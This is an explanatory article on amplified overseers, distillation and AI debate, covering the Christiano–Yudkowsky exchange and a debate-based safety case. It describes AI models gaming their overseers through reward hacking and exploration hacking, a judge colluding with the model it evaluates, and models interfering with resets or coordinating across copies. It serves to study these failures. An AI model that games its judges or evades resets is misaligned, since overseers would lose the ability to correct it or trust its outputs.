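# Gaps between an amplified overseer and the model distilled from it or trained against it

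## How an amplified overseer is used to train a model, and where the two can come apart

An amplified overseer is a human judge with AI assistance that extends what the human can answer or check. The assistance may come from copies of a model that work on parts of a question, or from two models that argue in front of the judge. Developers want to train models on the answers or verdicts of such overseers. Because the overseer is slow and expensive, people end up using the trained model instead, and that model may have learned the overseer's answers imperfectly, or learned how to win approval that the overseer should have withheld. Researchers have disagreed about how serious these problems are since the first proposals of the late 2010s.

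The wider field is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) defines the field's central question as whether a bounded overseer can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using substantially fewer resources.

### Why anyone wants a stronger judge

Training needs a signal of how well the model is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, are "beyond human scale", meaning that nobody can perform them alone or take in enough of the situation to judge the result. Waiting to see how things turn out can be slow; for a public transit system, they put the delay at ten years per data point.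 If the reward is instead something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, a capable model may do best by keeping up appearances or manipulating the users.

People miss a lot even in ordinary work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial of journal peer review in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. As AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, it becomes impossible for people to approve every action, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research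 Priorities* (2026), which lists AI-assisted oversight among the remedies.

The usual response is to redefine a good answer, for training purposes, as one that a better-equipped judge would approve. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls for feedback as good as the human could give if they understood all the reasons the AI system produced its output and could reflect on the decision without limit. No human can meet this standard, but the hope is that AI assistance brings ordinary people closer to it. The same document gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

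### Iterated distillation and amplification

The best-known recipe for building such a judge and training on it is iterated distillation and amplification. It starts with a human H and a model M. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Amp(M) is the amplified overseer. In the version that Christiano and colleagues worked out, the steps are these:

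1. H receives a question, say which of two transit designs a city should build.
2. H writes a sub-question, such as what each design would cost, and a copy of M answers it. H does this a fixed number of times.
3. H reads the sub-answers, decides how to weigh them, and writes an answer to the original question.
4. After many such questions, the developers train a model on the pairs of question and answer, so that it produces the answer directly, with no human and no sub-questions.
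5. The new model replaces M, which gives H better assistants, and the process starts again.

Amplification is the work up to H's answer, and it produces a system that is more capable than M alone but slower. Distillation is the training that follows, which turns the slow system into a fast model. A round consists of one amplification and one distillation. The trained model is the model that distillation produces, whether developers deploy it or use it in the next round.

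At the start M answers at random and H gets no useful help, so the first trained model can learn only what H manages alone. In theory, growth after that is fast. Suppose H asks five sub-questions each time and every copy is perfect. The first trained model does the work of one person, and the second does the work of six, H plus five helpers. The third does the work of 31 and the fifth the work of 781, although H never handles more than five sub-answers at a time. If the process continued forever, it would reach what Paul Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a vast tree of people consulting one another. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient for the next model to improve. If ten copies under H's direction do even 10% better than one copy, the next model has something to learn.

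In the 2018 experiments, on toy algorithmic tasks, the trained model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The distillation error is the difference between what the overseer would do or approve and what the trained model does. The trained model does not have to reach its answers the way the overseer did. Christiano and colleagues use the breakdown into sub-questions only to generate training data, and they expect the model to find its own shortcuts, which make it fast. They also point out that the training questions must cover the sub-questions H will ask as well as the questions people care about, since the model will have to answer both.

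### What AlphaGo Zero had and amplification lacks

A very similar loop had already produced a superhuman Go player, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). Its neural network took a board position and output a probability for each move, p, and an estimate, v, of who would win. Before each move in training, a tree search guided by the network ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. The search produced its own move probabilities, π, which were usually much better than p. Training then moved p towards π, and the improved network made the next search stronger. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay from October 2017, compares the search to amplification and the training of the network to distillation.

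The Go program also shows how much weaker a fast copy can be than the amplified system it learned from. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when playing without search, while the program with search reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero kept its search when it played, but a developer who deploys only the trained model from the last round of amplification gives up the equivalent of that search.

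The more important difference lies in where errors get corrected. The network's training minimised

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual winner of the game and θ stands for the network's weights. The middle term shrinks as the network's moves come to resemble the search's moves. The first shrinks as its predictions come to match the real result, and the last only keeps the weights small. Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the copying term and none to z. If the network overrates a position, the search will steer games into it, the program will lose some of them, and the losses will pull the estimate down. If H wrongly believes that a contract clause is safe, no event inside the training process contradicts H.

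A commenter on the 2017 essay observed that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even when both sides play at random, so the program always gets a signal from outside itself. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that their method has no external objective. Instead, the way the human, H, combines the sub-answers implicitly defines a good answer, and it is hard to see what else could define one for questions that mix facts with value judgments. The result therefore depends entirely on H and on how faithfully each round passes on what H did.

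*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another way to strengthen a judge. Two copies of a model state their answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. At deployment, developers can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

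### Copying answers and earning approval

Developers can use an amplified overseer to train a model in two ways. In imitation training, the overseer writes answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reward training, the model writes answers, the overseer judges them, and reinforcement learning makes the approved kinds of answer more likely. Hubinger calls the corresponding versions of amplification "imitative amplification" and "approval-based amplification."

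Imitation training and reward training differ in who writes the answers the model learns from. Imitation training raises the probability the model gives to answers drawn from Amp(M), so the overseer wrote every target. Reward training raises the average verdict on answers drawn from the model itself, which may be unlike anything the overseer would have written. This is the appeal of reward training, since people can often recognise good work they could not have done, but it is also why some researchers distrust it.

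Most current practice with AI overseers is closer to reward training. In experiments the overseer is usually a language model, called the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a small, fixed Gemini model judge a stronger one's answers and trained the stronger model on the verdicts. They chose this setup because they think AI development could naturally proceed this way, with each generation of models judging the next on tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or summarizing very long documents.

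### Four things that are easy to run together

It is common to speak of "what the overseer wants" as if that were one thing. Take a personal assistant that drafts contracts, and a shop owner who asks it for a lease. At least four things need separate names:

1. The ideal verdict is what the owner would think of the draft after understanding every clause and reflecting for as long as necessary.
2. The overseer's actual verdict is what a lawyer concludes after an hour with the draft and an AI system that looks for flaws.
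3. The verdict of a learned stand-in comes from a cheaper model that has learned to predict the lawyer's conclusions, and that scores the drafts for which no lawyer has time.
4. The trained model's behaviour is the lease that the owner receives.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws a coarser version of this distinction in *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, which separates the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. An amplified overseer introduces a second proxy, because a stand-in usually replaces the resource-intensive overseer for most of the training. Irving and colleagues planned from the outset to let a reward predictor judge most debates in place of people. They argued that the predictor could be less capable than the debaters, because judging is easier than debating,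 and that showing the same debate to a person and to the predictor would measure how well the two agree. Imitation training can involve a stand-in too. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model to predict H's sub-questions and final answers, and used it instead of H to generate the data. In its strategy document, DeepMind accepts that judges requiring fewer resources will be less accurate than the oversight they replace, in exchange for making it practical to oversee vastly more cases.

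Much of the research on scalable oversight studies the gap between the ideal verdict and the actual one. A protocol can make this gap small, and the model trained with it can still give bad answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) treats training and checking as separate tasks. When people cannot compute the right answers themselves, they need a training process that teaches a model to compute them and a way to check that the trained model does.

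### Three routes from a good overseer to a bad lease

The simplest cause of a gap is an error in copying. Suppose the overseer always limits the tenant's liability for damage to the building. The assistant learns this from thousands of shop and office leases, but leaves the limit out of a lease for a market stall, a type of contract that was rare in its training. The overseer would have caught the omission if it had been asked to check the lease.

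Errors can also build up over rounds. In the next round, copies of this assistant help the overseer check drafts, and one of them marks a lease without the limit as complete. If the human does not notice, the faulty lease becomes an approved answer, and the next model learns to omit the limit. If ten assistants each make an error in one of every hundred answers, independently, nearly one question in ten reaches the human with at least one bad sub-answer. How many of these errors affect the next model's training depends on how many the human catches.

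On the remaining route, the model learns to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Say the lawyer tends to approve clauses that cite a statute in a confident tone. Under reward training, drafts with such clauses score well whether or not the statute applies, so the assistant writes more of them. The assistant need not intend to deceive, because reinforcement favours whatever the overseer accepts. Gaining reward through the overseer's errors instead of through better work is called reward hacking. Overoptimization occurs when training against an imperfect measure goes so far that the measured score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers often track how far training has gone by the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. To compute it, they sample answers from the trained model, divide the probability it gives each answer by the probability the starting model gave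 it, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The value is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model's answers become ones that the starting model would seldom have produced.

### What an "ideal judge" leaves open

The last of these routes can stay open even when the overseer is right about nearly all the answers it ordinarily sees, because training may steer the model toward the few strange answers that the overseer gets wrong. An overseer that also judged those answers correctly would close the route.

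A judge with the same false-positive rate, the share of bad drafts it accepts, can be reliable on easy work and unreliable on hard work. Suppose a judge accepts every good draft and one bad draft in a hundred. On easy work, where half of the model's drafts are good, about 99% of the accepted drafts are good. On work so hard that only one draft in a thousand is good, about 91% of the accepted drafts are bad. Reinforcement then makes the accepted drafts more common, including the bad ones. This changes the mix of drafts the judge sees, so its accuracy measured before training may no longer hold.

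If an overseer judged every possible answer correctly, a model trained on its rewards would have no overseer errors to exploit. The model could still write a bad lease for a customer unlike any in the training data, because the overseer's correct verdicts covered only the drafts seen in training. According to DeepMind's document, a limited supply of expensive oversight may secure good behaviour in the average case but leave rare, serious failures. Imitating a flawless overseer has the same weakness. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification reaches HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training time.

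## The view that an imperfect copy is good enough

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2018 paper on amplification, did not think his plan needed flawless imitation. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to the plan, with Christiano's answers printed between them. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as the person, but feared that this safety might vanish quickly once the imitation became inexact. Christiano replied that exact imitation was implausible and that he meant to get safety another way.

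### Mistakes that serve no purpose

In Christiano's view, misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble," so a rough copy of the overseer is not necessarily misaligned. An optimization pressure is any process that compares many possibilities and keeps the ones that score best by some standard, such as reinforcement on an overseer's verdicts or a search inside the model for good plans. If no such process favours a bad end, a weak copy will make many mistakes, but they will not systematically push toward one.

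Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 leases and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 95% of ordinary mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated to what the reviewer tends to miss, about five get through. If they were selected to get past the reviewer, all 100 may get through. The assistant has the same error rate in both cases, so by that measure it copies the overseer equally well. Christiano wanted copies whose mistakes weren't selected to get past review. He expected these copies to "mess up all over the place" and perhaps to be too incompetent to use, which he counted as a separate problem. He wanted to set things up so that "being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment."

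Christiano acknowledged that the line between harmless and harmful error is not always sharp. If a system estimates what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that scores best, a small error in the estimate can become a large one, because the search tends to find strategies that the estimate overrates. He therefore wanted to train what researchers call a corrigible assistant, which does what its user would approve of, keeps the user informed and accepts correction. This goal is more forgiving of errors. Christiano compared the task to breeding animals for docility, which should be much easier than breeding them to care about one complicated goal.

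In the discussion that followed the exchange, a participant recalled a thought experiment they had once argued over with Christiano, in which humans sincerely try to help aliens with a very important task. Christiano thought the aliens could train the humans to be useful without causing a catastrophe. The participant had doubted it, since humans would miss countless details of alien life, but later warmed to the idea because there are not many ways to cause a catastrophe on that scale, and a helper can recognise most of them without understanding everything its user cares about.

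Another commenter objected that people who work for others often work against them, so of course there is pressure towards misalignment. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove that pressure and had never claimed to have done so. He listed three sources of it that still troubled him. The people inside the amplified system may have to run powerful searches to stay competitive, and may be unable to control those searches. Ideas may spread through a large group because they are good at spreading. And a person's way of working may produce harmful goal-directed behaviour, at random or in certain situations. All three can arise within the amplified overseer, so even an exact copy would have them.

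### The conditions for preserving alignment

Christiano's argument about repeated rounds is an induction in which each model's safety depends on the safety of the one before. It starts with a model M that is too weak to pursue a harmful aim. The amplified overseer Amp(M) is more capable than M, and it is no less safe if combining the human with copies of M adds no harmful search. Amp(M) then oversees the training of the next model. If Amp(M) catches every harmful aim that training begins to produce, the next model is also safe and can take M's place. The next model need not match Amp(M), but its copies must be competent enough to help the human in the following round.

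For this to work, the overseer has to remain more capable than the model in training. Christiano thought much of the pessimism about AI safety came from picturing people trying to control a model far more intelligent than themselves. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, improves a model by small adjustments, so developers never have to face such a large gap. In his example, they can have an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they build one with an IQ of 200. Amplification is supposed to make the overseer more capable than the new model. Even if amplification failed, he expected the overseer to be only slightly less capable than the model.

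A capable overseer can still miss a harmful side effect if it sees only the model's output. Christiano proposes informed oversight, which gives the overseer insight into the model's reasoning. For example, the model might share its weights with a second model that generates explanations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly in light of that knowledge. Suppose an assistant adds a renewal clause to a lease, and this clause, combined with one forty pages earlier, lets the landlord double the rent. A reviewer who reads only the new clause may approve it, but would not if they learned that the assistant had worked out the doubled rent.

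"Knowing" here includes habits that the system cannot put into words, much like a person's unconscious biases. It excludes harm that the system could not have foreseen. For example, if an assistant jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, no insight into its reasoning would have revealed the problem.

The model must also behave acceptably on inputs that never came up in training. Christiano wanted a model that never gives an output the overseer would judge catastrophic, and he saw three ways to pursue this, none of them sufficient alone:

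- In adversarial training, a second system hunts for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train on what it finds. The hunt will miss some. If the Nth kind of failure took 2ᴺ seconds to find, the first ten would take about half an hour altogether and the fortieth alone about 35,000 years.
- Verification seeks a mathematical certificate that no input leads to bad behaviour. This needs a formal specification of bad behaviour, which nobody has, so Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer in its place.
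- Transparency tools show what happens inside the model. Deliberate harm takes intelligence, and gradient descent makes a part of a network intelligent only by exercising it on the training data. Whatever would carry out a harmful plan should therefore be active during training, where an overseer can look for it. But if developers train away each failure that the tools reveal, they may be left with the failures that the tools cannot show.

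The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now treats worst-case behaviour as an estimation problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary testing cannot provide the estimate when failures are very rare. If a failure occurs once in a billion uses, a million test runs have about one chance in a thousand of finding it. ARC hopes to calculate the rate from the model's internal workings instead. Its guiding principle is that, for any network architecture, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling. The average-case version of this principle concerns random instances of the architecture.

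Christiano also thought a method that slowed developers down even tenfold was "almost totally doomed." He had given up on an earlier idea of training a huge collection of predictors and checking them against one another.

He called informed oversight and reliability hard problems, and his argument also assumed that amplification works at all. He wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either problem was impossible to solve, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed." In his view, then, the copy can be much less capable than the overseer, but only if the training process can detect and remove the few kinds of error that matter.

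### The 2018 experiments

Later in 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested the amplification loop on five kinds of puzzle. In each, a model had to answer questions about a body of facts, such as a list of all the connections in a network. A hand-written program replaced the human H and split each question into easier ones.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
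| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after a fixed reshuffling of 64 items, repeated up to 63 times? | Ask about half as many repetitions, twice in a row | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one of 64 variables, some defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition, ask for the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
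| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point to another in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

For example, to find where an item lands after 13 reshuffles, the program queries the model for the item's position after six. It then queries the model for where an item starting from that position would be after six more, and looks up the last move itself. The program never solves the whole question, and the facts it looks up are always correct.

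A second network, trained to imitate the program, generated the training data. Christiano and colleagues had to keep retraining this network because the program's decisions depended on the model's sub-answers, which changed as the model improved. They began with puzzles of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

For comparison, the researchers trained networks in the ordinary way on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed, at worst, modestly more training steps than ordinary training. It took about twice as much computation per question, because the two networks each had to run three to ten times to produce one training answer. That increase is well within Christiano's tenfold limit, and the researchers kept the total time the same by generating the data on a parallel machine.

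The largest difference was in how much outside help the networks needed. Ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program. Amplification needed less help because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, but thought that the advantage would remain.

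The model copied the amplified system imperfectly throughout. On the permutation task, the amplified system did slightly worse on questions at one level of difficulty than the model did on questions one level easier, because several of the model's sub-answers had to be correct at once. The model learned the harder questions despite these losses.

The experiments could not test the part of Christiano's case that concerns safety. A computer could check every answer, and the program standing in for the human made no errors of judgment. All the training was imitation, so no model could gain by winning approval for a bad answer, and answers of a few symbols left little room for hidden side effects. The researchers used neither informed oversight nor any of the worst-case methods. They also said their results gave no evidence on whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts.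 In 2018, Christiano expected good demonstrations of this within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he conceded that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

### Judging well and training robustly

Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy keeps several of Christiano's conditions and sorts them by the kind of failure they address. Specification gaming occurs when the reward or training data favour behaviour the developers do not want, and amplified oversight is meant to prevent it by producing better verdicts. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. Robust training is meant to prevent this by finding more inputs on which the model needs those verdicts. Between these two steps, developers have to train the model with a limited supply of verdicts.

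One of the strategy's examples shows why better verdicts may not be enough. Developers reward a model for each piece of its code that they accept and use. The model might learn to write good code or just to get code accepted. If the reviewers never made a mistake, both goals would earn the model the same reward throughout training, and they would lead to different behavior only when the model later gained permissions that let it bypass review.

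Like Christiano, DeepMind's researchers rely on small steps. They assume "approximate continuity," meaning that general capability will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually, although progress may be very fast in calendar time. If this holds, developers can use each generation of models, once aligned, to judge the next.

The strategy also includes an argument that an unreliable judge can be good enough. If a judge lets a certain kind of bad behaviour pass half the time, its verdicts in the other half are probably enough to train the behaviour away. A judge colluding with the model would therefore have to let the behaviour pass almost every time, and developers could expose it by planting realistic fake failures. The argument works for random lapses, but if an honest judge always overlooks a particular flaw, training does nothing to discourage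 that flaw.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers a worst case in which a model misbehaves only when it sees an input its developers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The developers might generate the internal activity the factors would cause and train the model to behave well in that state. They would have to avoid states in which the model in effect believes that they want the bad action. The paper also recommends keeping some inspection tools out of training. If bad behaviour disappears after training on a judge's verdicts, the model may have improved or may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect, and only a tool kept out of training can help tell which.

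DeepMind's researchers do not expect to close every gap this way. They plan to monitor the trained model and restrict its access to other systems, as a company would with an employee it did not trust. They call the whole approach a research agenda and say they do not know whether informed oversight will work in practice.

### A safety case that allows for rare errors

The most explicit recent version of the view accepts that the trained model will sometimes be wrong and tries to limit how often. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. In the sketch, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman model for research. The model works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends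 back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes all of several debates about whether it contains false claims.

The argument has four steps. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well. A model that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. During deployment the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε. And at that rate the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. These steps rest on the following assumptions:

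1. The debaters explore enough. A model might avoid a strong counterargument in training so that training never reinforces it, a behaviour known as exploration hacking. Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees against this.
2. Training converges to an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by playing differently. The evidence that ordinary training can find this state comes from much simpler games, and Buhl and colleagues call it weak.
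3. No debater can win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can locate with the computing power available. They place their hopes in a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each.
4. The answers are stable, so that small changes in those probabilities do not reverse the result. On an unstable question the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but useless.
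5. An exhaustive debate, with every argument and counterargument heard, would reach the truth. It might not if a debater used one word in two senses and the judges saw only the final steps.
6. The human input is good. Random errors should wash out over the course of training, but systematic ones do not. The model that simulates the human judges must not add systematic errors of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest requirements to meet.
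7. Training continues during deployment, with the same rewards and at short enough intervals to correct the model as circumstances change.
8. The stakes are low, in the sense that a small number of bad actions can do only a small amount of damage.

A formula shows which errors continued training can remove. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions between one retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, would be of the order of

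ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term comes from the delay before retraining. It equals ρk/√T per decision, which shrinks over time. The second comes from the errors that remain even when training has succeeded, and it stays at ρε′ per decision. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 0.001, then, ignoring constant factors, the first term is 0.1 per decision after 10,000 decisions and the second is 0.001. The two are equal after 100 million decisions, and after that the second is larger. Continued training can thus correct a model that drifts away from its overseer, but not mistakes that the overseer rewards.

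The last step of the argument also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, one action in a thousand is bad, and sabotaging a research project takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more of them. But a model that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same error rate. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as it can, and they rely on the resets to keep runs from coordinating. They acknowledge that a model might interfere with the resets, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

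They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI safety cases with established practice in safety-critical industries and objects more broadly that developers of alignment safety cases tend to justify a system once it is finished. It argues that a safety case should instead guide the reduction of hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues base their argument on the training method and require training to continue after deployment.

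They also say that the low-stakes assumption will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If one action can do irreparable harm, retraining afterwards comes too late. One of their ideas is to apply the same checks to candidate actions before the model carries any of them out. They also hope that human judges make fewer mistakes about severe harms than about trivial ones, so that the errors left after training would be mostly minor.

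## The view that alignment is lost quickly when the copy is inexact

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered exact imitation the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would remain trustworthy even in situations nobody had tested. But he thought any AI able to imitate people exactly would itself be dangerous, and he expected most approximations to lose the safety of the original. Christiano wasn't counting on exactness, so the safety of his plan depended heavily on how quickly trustworthiness fades as the copy gets worse.

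### X and only X

Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube in few moves. They can run any candidate, check that the cube is solved and count the moves, so they can use reinforcement learning to train a model to write such programs. But a program could solve the cube just as well while also driving the computer's memory chips in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals, and it would earn the same score.

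The developers want a program optimized for X and only X, but no simple test of the output measures that. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. The radio signal stands for any harmful side effect, Y, that the developers haven't thought to check for. He added that careless developers have an advantage because they can train on the test for X and stop there, while careful ones have to solve new problems first. He found it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would together take careful developers an extra two years.

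If a trustworthy programmer wouldn't hide a transmitter in the program, an exact imitation of that programmer wouldn't either, so nobody needs to list the possible unwanted behaviors. Christiano agreed, but he was relying on informed oversight rather than exact imitation to catch such behaviors.

### Three ways of being nearly right

Yudkowsky considered three meanings of "nearly exact." One is that the copy's outputs are a small distance from the person's outputs. He expected this to lose the guarantee "pretty damn fast against smart adversarial perturbations," meaning small changes selected for their effect. In a 5,000-word lease, for example, the tenant's protection might depend on a single "not," and a copy without it would still match 99.98% of the original's words. A process that drops one word at random would remove the "not" in about one of every 5,000 leases, while one that searches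 for the most harmful deletion would remove it every time. Ordinary imitation training provides roughly this kind of closeness, and only on average over its training data.

Yudkowsky thought that a copy that behaved exactly like Paul Christiano but was five IQ points less clever would leave a pretty good guarantee of safety. Such a copy might write a program that wastes moves but wouldn't hide a transmitter in it. The guarantee holds only if the copy differs in no other way and the developers know that for sure. Christiano was hoping for something similar, a copy that makes many mistakes without pursuing harmful ends. They therefore agreed that some inexact copies are safe, but disagreed about whether training can produce one and whether developers could recognise it.

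The last possibility is a copy that a human inspector can't distinguish from the person. Yudkowsky saw no guarantee in this case against side effects that a human can't detect, which he said "covers an enormous amount of lethal territory." For the same reason, he thought people could not make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its outputs before using them. An amplified overseer would detect more side effects than an unaided inspector, but the guarantee would still cover only those it could detect.

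### Why the imitator may be more capable than the person

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program can beat the nineteenth-century master Shusaku with any strong moves, but to convince a scholar that it is Shusaku, it must find the moves he would have made. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own. By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for a human under the closest examination would probably be smarter than any human on Earth.

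A plan that relies on exact imitation has two problems. First, AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous would probably arrive before any that could imitate people exactly, and nobody could use the plan in the meantime. Second, the imitator would itself be an extremely powerful AI that nobody had yet aligned. Developers could use a weaker imitator, but it would be an inexact copy. Christiano "totally" agreed that exact imitation requires such a powerful system, and took this as a reason to pursue safety by other means.

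Yudkowsky also estimated how hard it would be to catch an unfaithful imitator by comparing its predictions with what people actually do. Suppose the people in the amplified system exchange a quadrillion messages, and an attacker can corrupt the result by tampering with a billion of them. The imitator then needs to give sabotage only a millionth of its probability. It gives each honest message 0.999999 times the probability that a faithful imitator would, so each real message the developers collect multiplies its odds against the faithful one by 0.999999. After a million samples the odds have fallen by a factor of about 2.7, and after seven million by about 1,100. Each sample was a day of one person's thinking, so seven million would take about 19,000 person-years. Yudkowsky doubled the figure because, among a million candidate imitators, some could gain on the faithful one by making lopsided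 bets. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per bad imitator would be enough, though he had lost confidence in this method for other reasons.

A very capable imitator is dangerous only if it pursues something besides imitation. In an interview that a commenter quoted under the exchange, Yudkowsky explained by analogy with evolution why he expected it to do so. Natural selection optimized humans only to spread copies of their genes, but humans ended up with hundreds of smaller goals, none of which is that one. Training a network hard enough to make it generally intelligent might likewise give it goals other than the one it was trained for. The analogy does show that training for a goal needn't instil it. Christiano replied, however, that evolution did nothing to prevent this outcome, whereas developers can train a model on cases where the intended goal and its rivals lead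 to different behaviour, or where the model seems to be unobserved.

### Imitations of imitations

Amplification combines many copies, and Yudkowsky doubted that the good intentions of the parts would carry over to the whole. He argued that if moral people operate the parts of a huge computer without understanding what it is computing, their morality doesn't affect the result. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He imagined assistants who know only arithmetic and work for a single day, which is long enough for them to learn algebra. He didn't see how any number of them could invent the technique unless they were following a program they didn't understand, and then they couldn't judge whether the program served good or bad ends. Christiano replied that he had assumed only that developers could combine good parts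 without adding a harmful search, not that good parts make a good whole.

The next model has to imitate this combined system, again imperfectly. Yudkowsky wrote D for the degree of imperfection that a scheme allows and called a copy of a person with that much imperfection a D-imitation. Developers produce a DD-imitation by repeatedly making D-imitations of amplified systems that consist of D-imitations. Yudkowsky then listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the plan. Christiano's replies come from different points in the exchange.

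| What Yudkowsky would need to believe | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| AI that can learn D-imitations and DD-imitations will exist before other, unaligned AI ends the world. | The copies can be much less capable than the people they imitate and still be safe. |
| Both kinds of imitation robustly preserve the goodness of the people. | Informed oversight and methods for worst-case behaviour would keep harmful aims out. |
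| Together the copies can perform a "pivotal act," one large enough to remove the danger from other AI projects, and the good intentions of the parts govern the whole. | The dispute is about how far people can split up thinking, and experiments on simple tasks could help to settle it. |
| Developers can trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully, or can get faithful imitation out of many untrustworthy ones. | Verification and transparency look more promising than checking many imitators against one another. |
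| About 100 trustworthy people can supply enough examples. | Needing a million people would not rule the plan out. |
| The method slows developers down by something like 20 times, not a million. | Even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal. |

These conditions work against one another. A larger D makes the imitations easier to learn but less likely to preserve the people's goodness or competence. Trusting a single AI to imitate faithfully would satisfy the fourth condition, but Yudkowsky asked why developers who could do that wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. Overall, he could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the plan work. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real. He thought other approaches to alignment faced the same ones, and he didn't see why Yudkowsky considered them about as hard as solving alignment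 from scratch.

### Armstrong's criticism

Also in March 2018, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. He had no real objection to distillation and thought that whether the copying works was an empirical question. His criticism would apply even if every copy were perfect.

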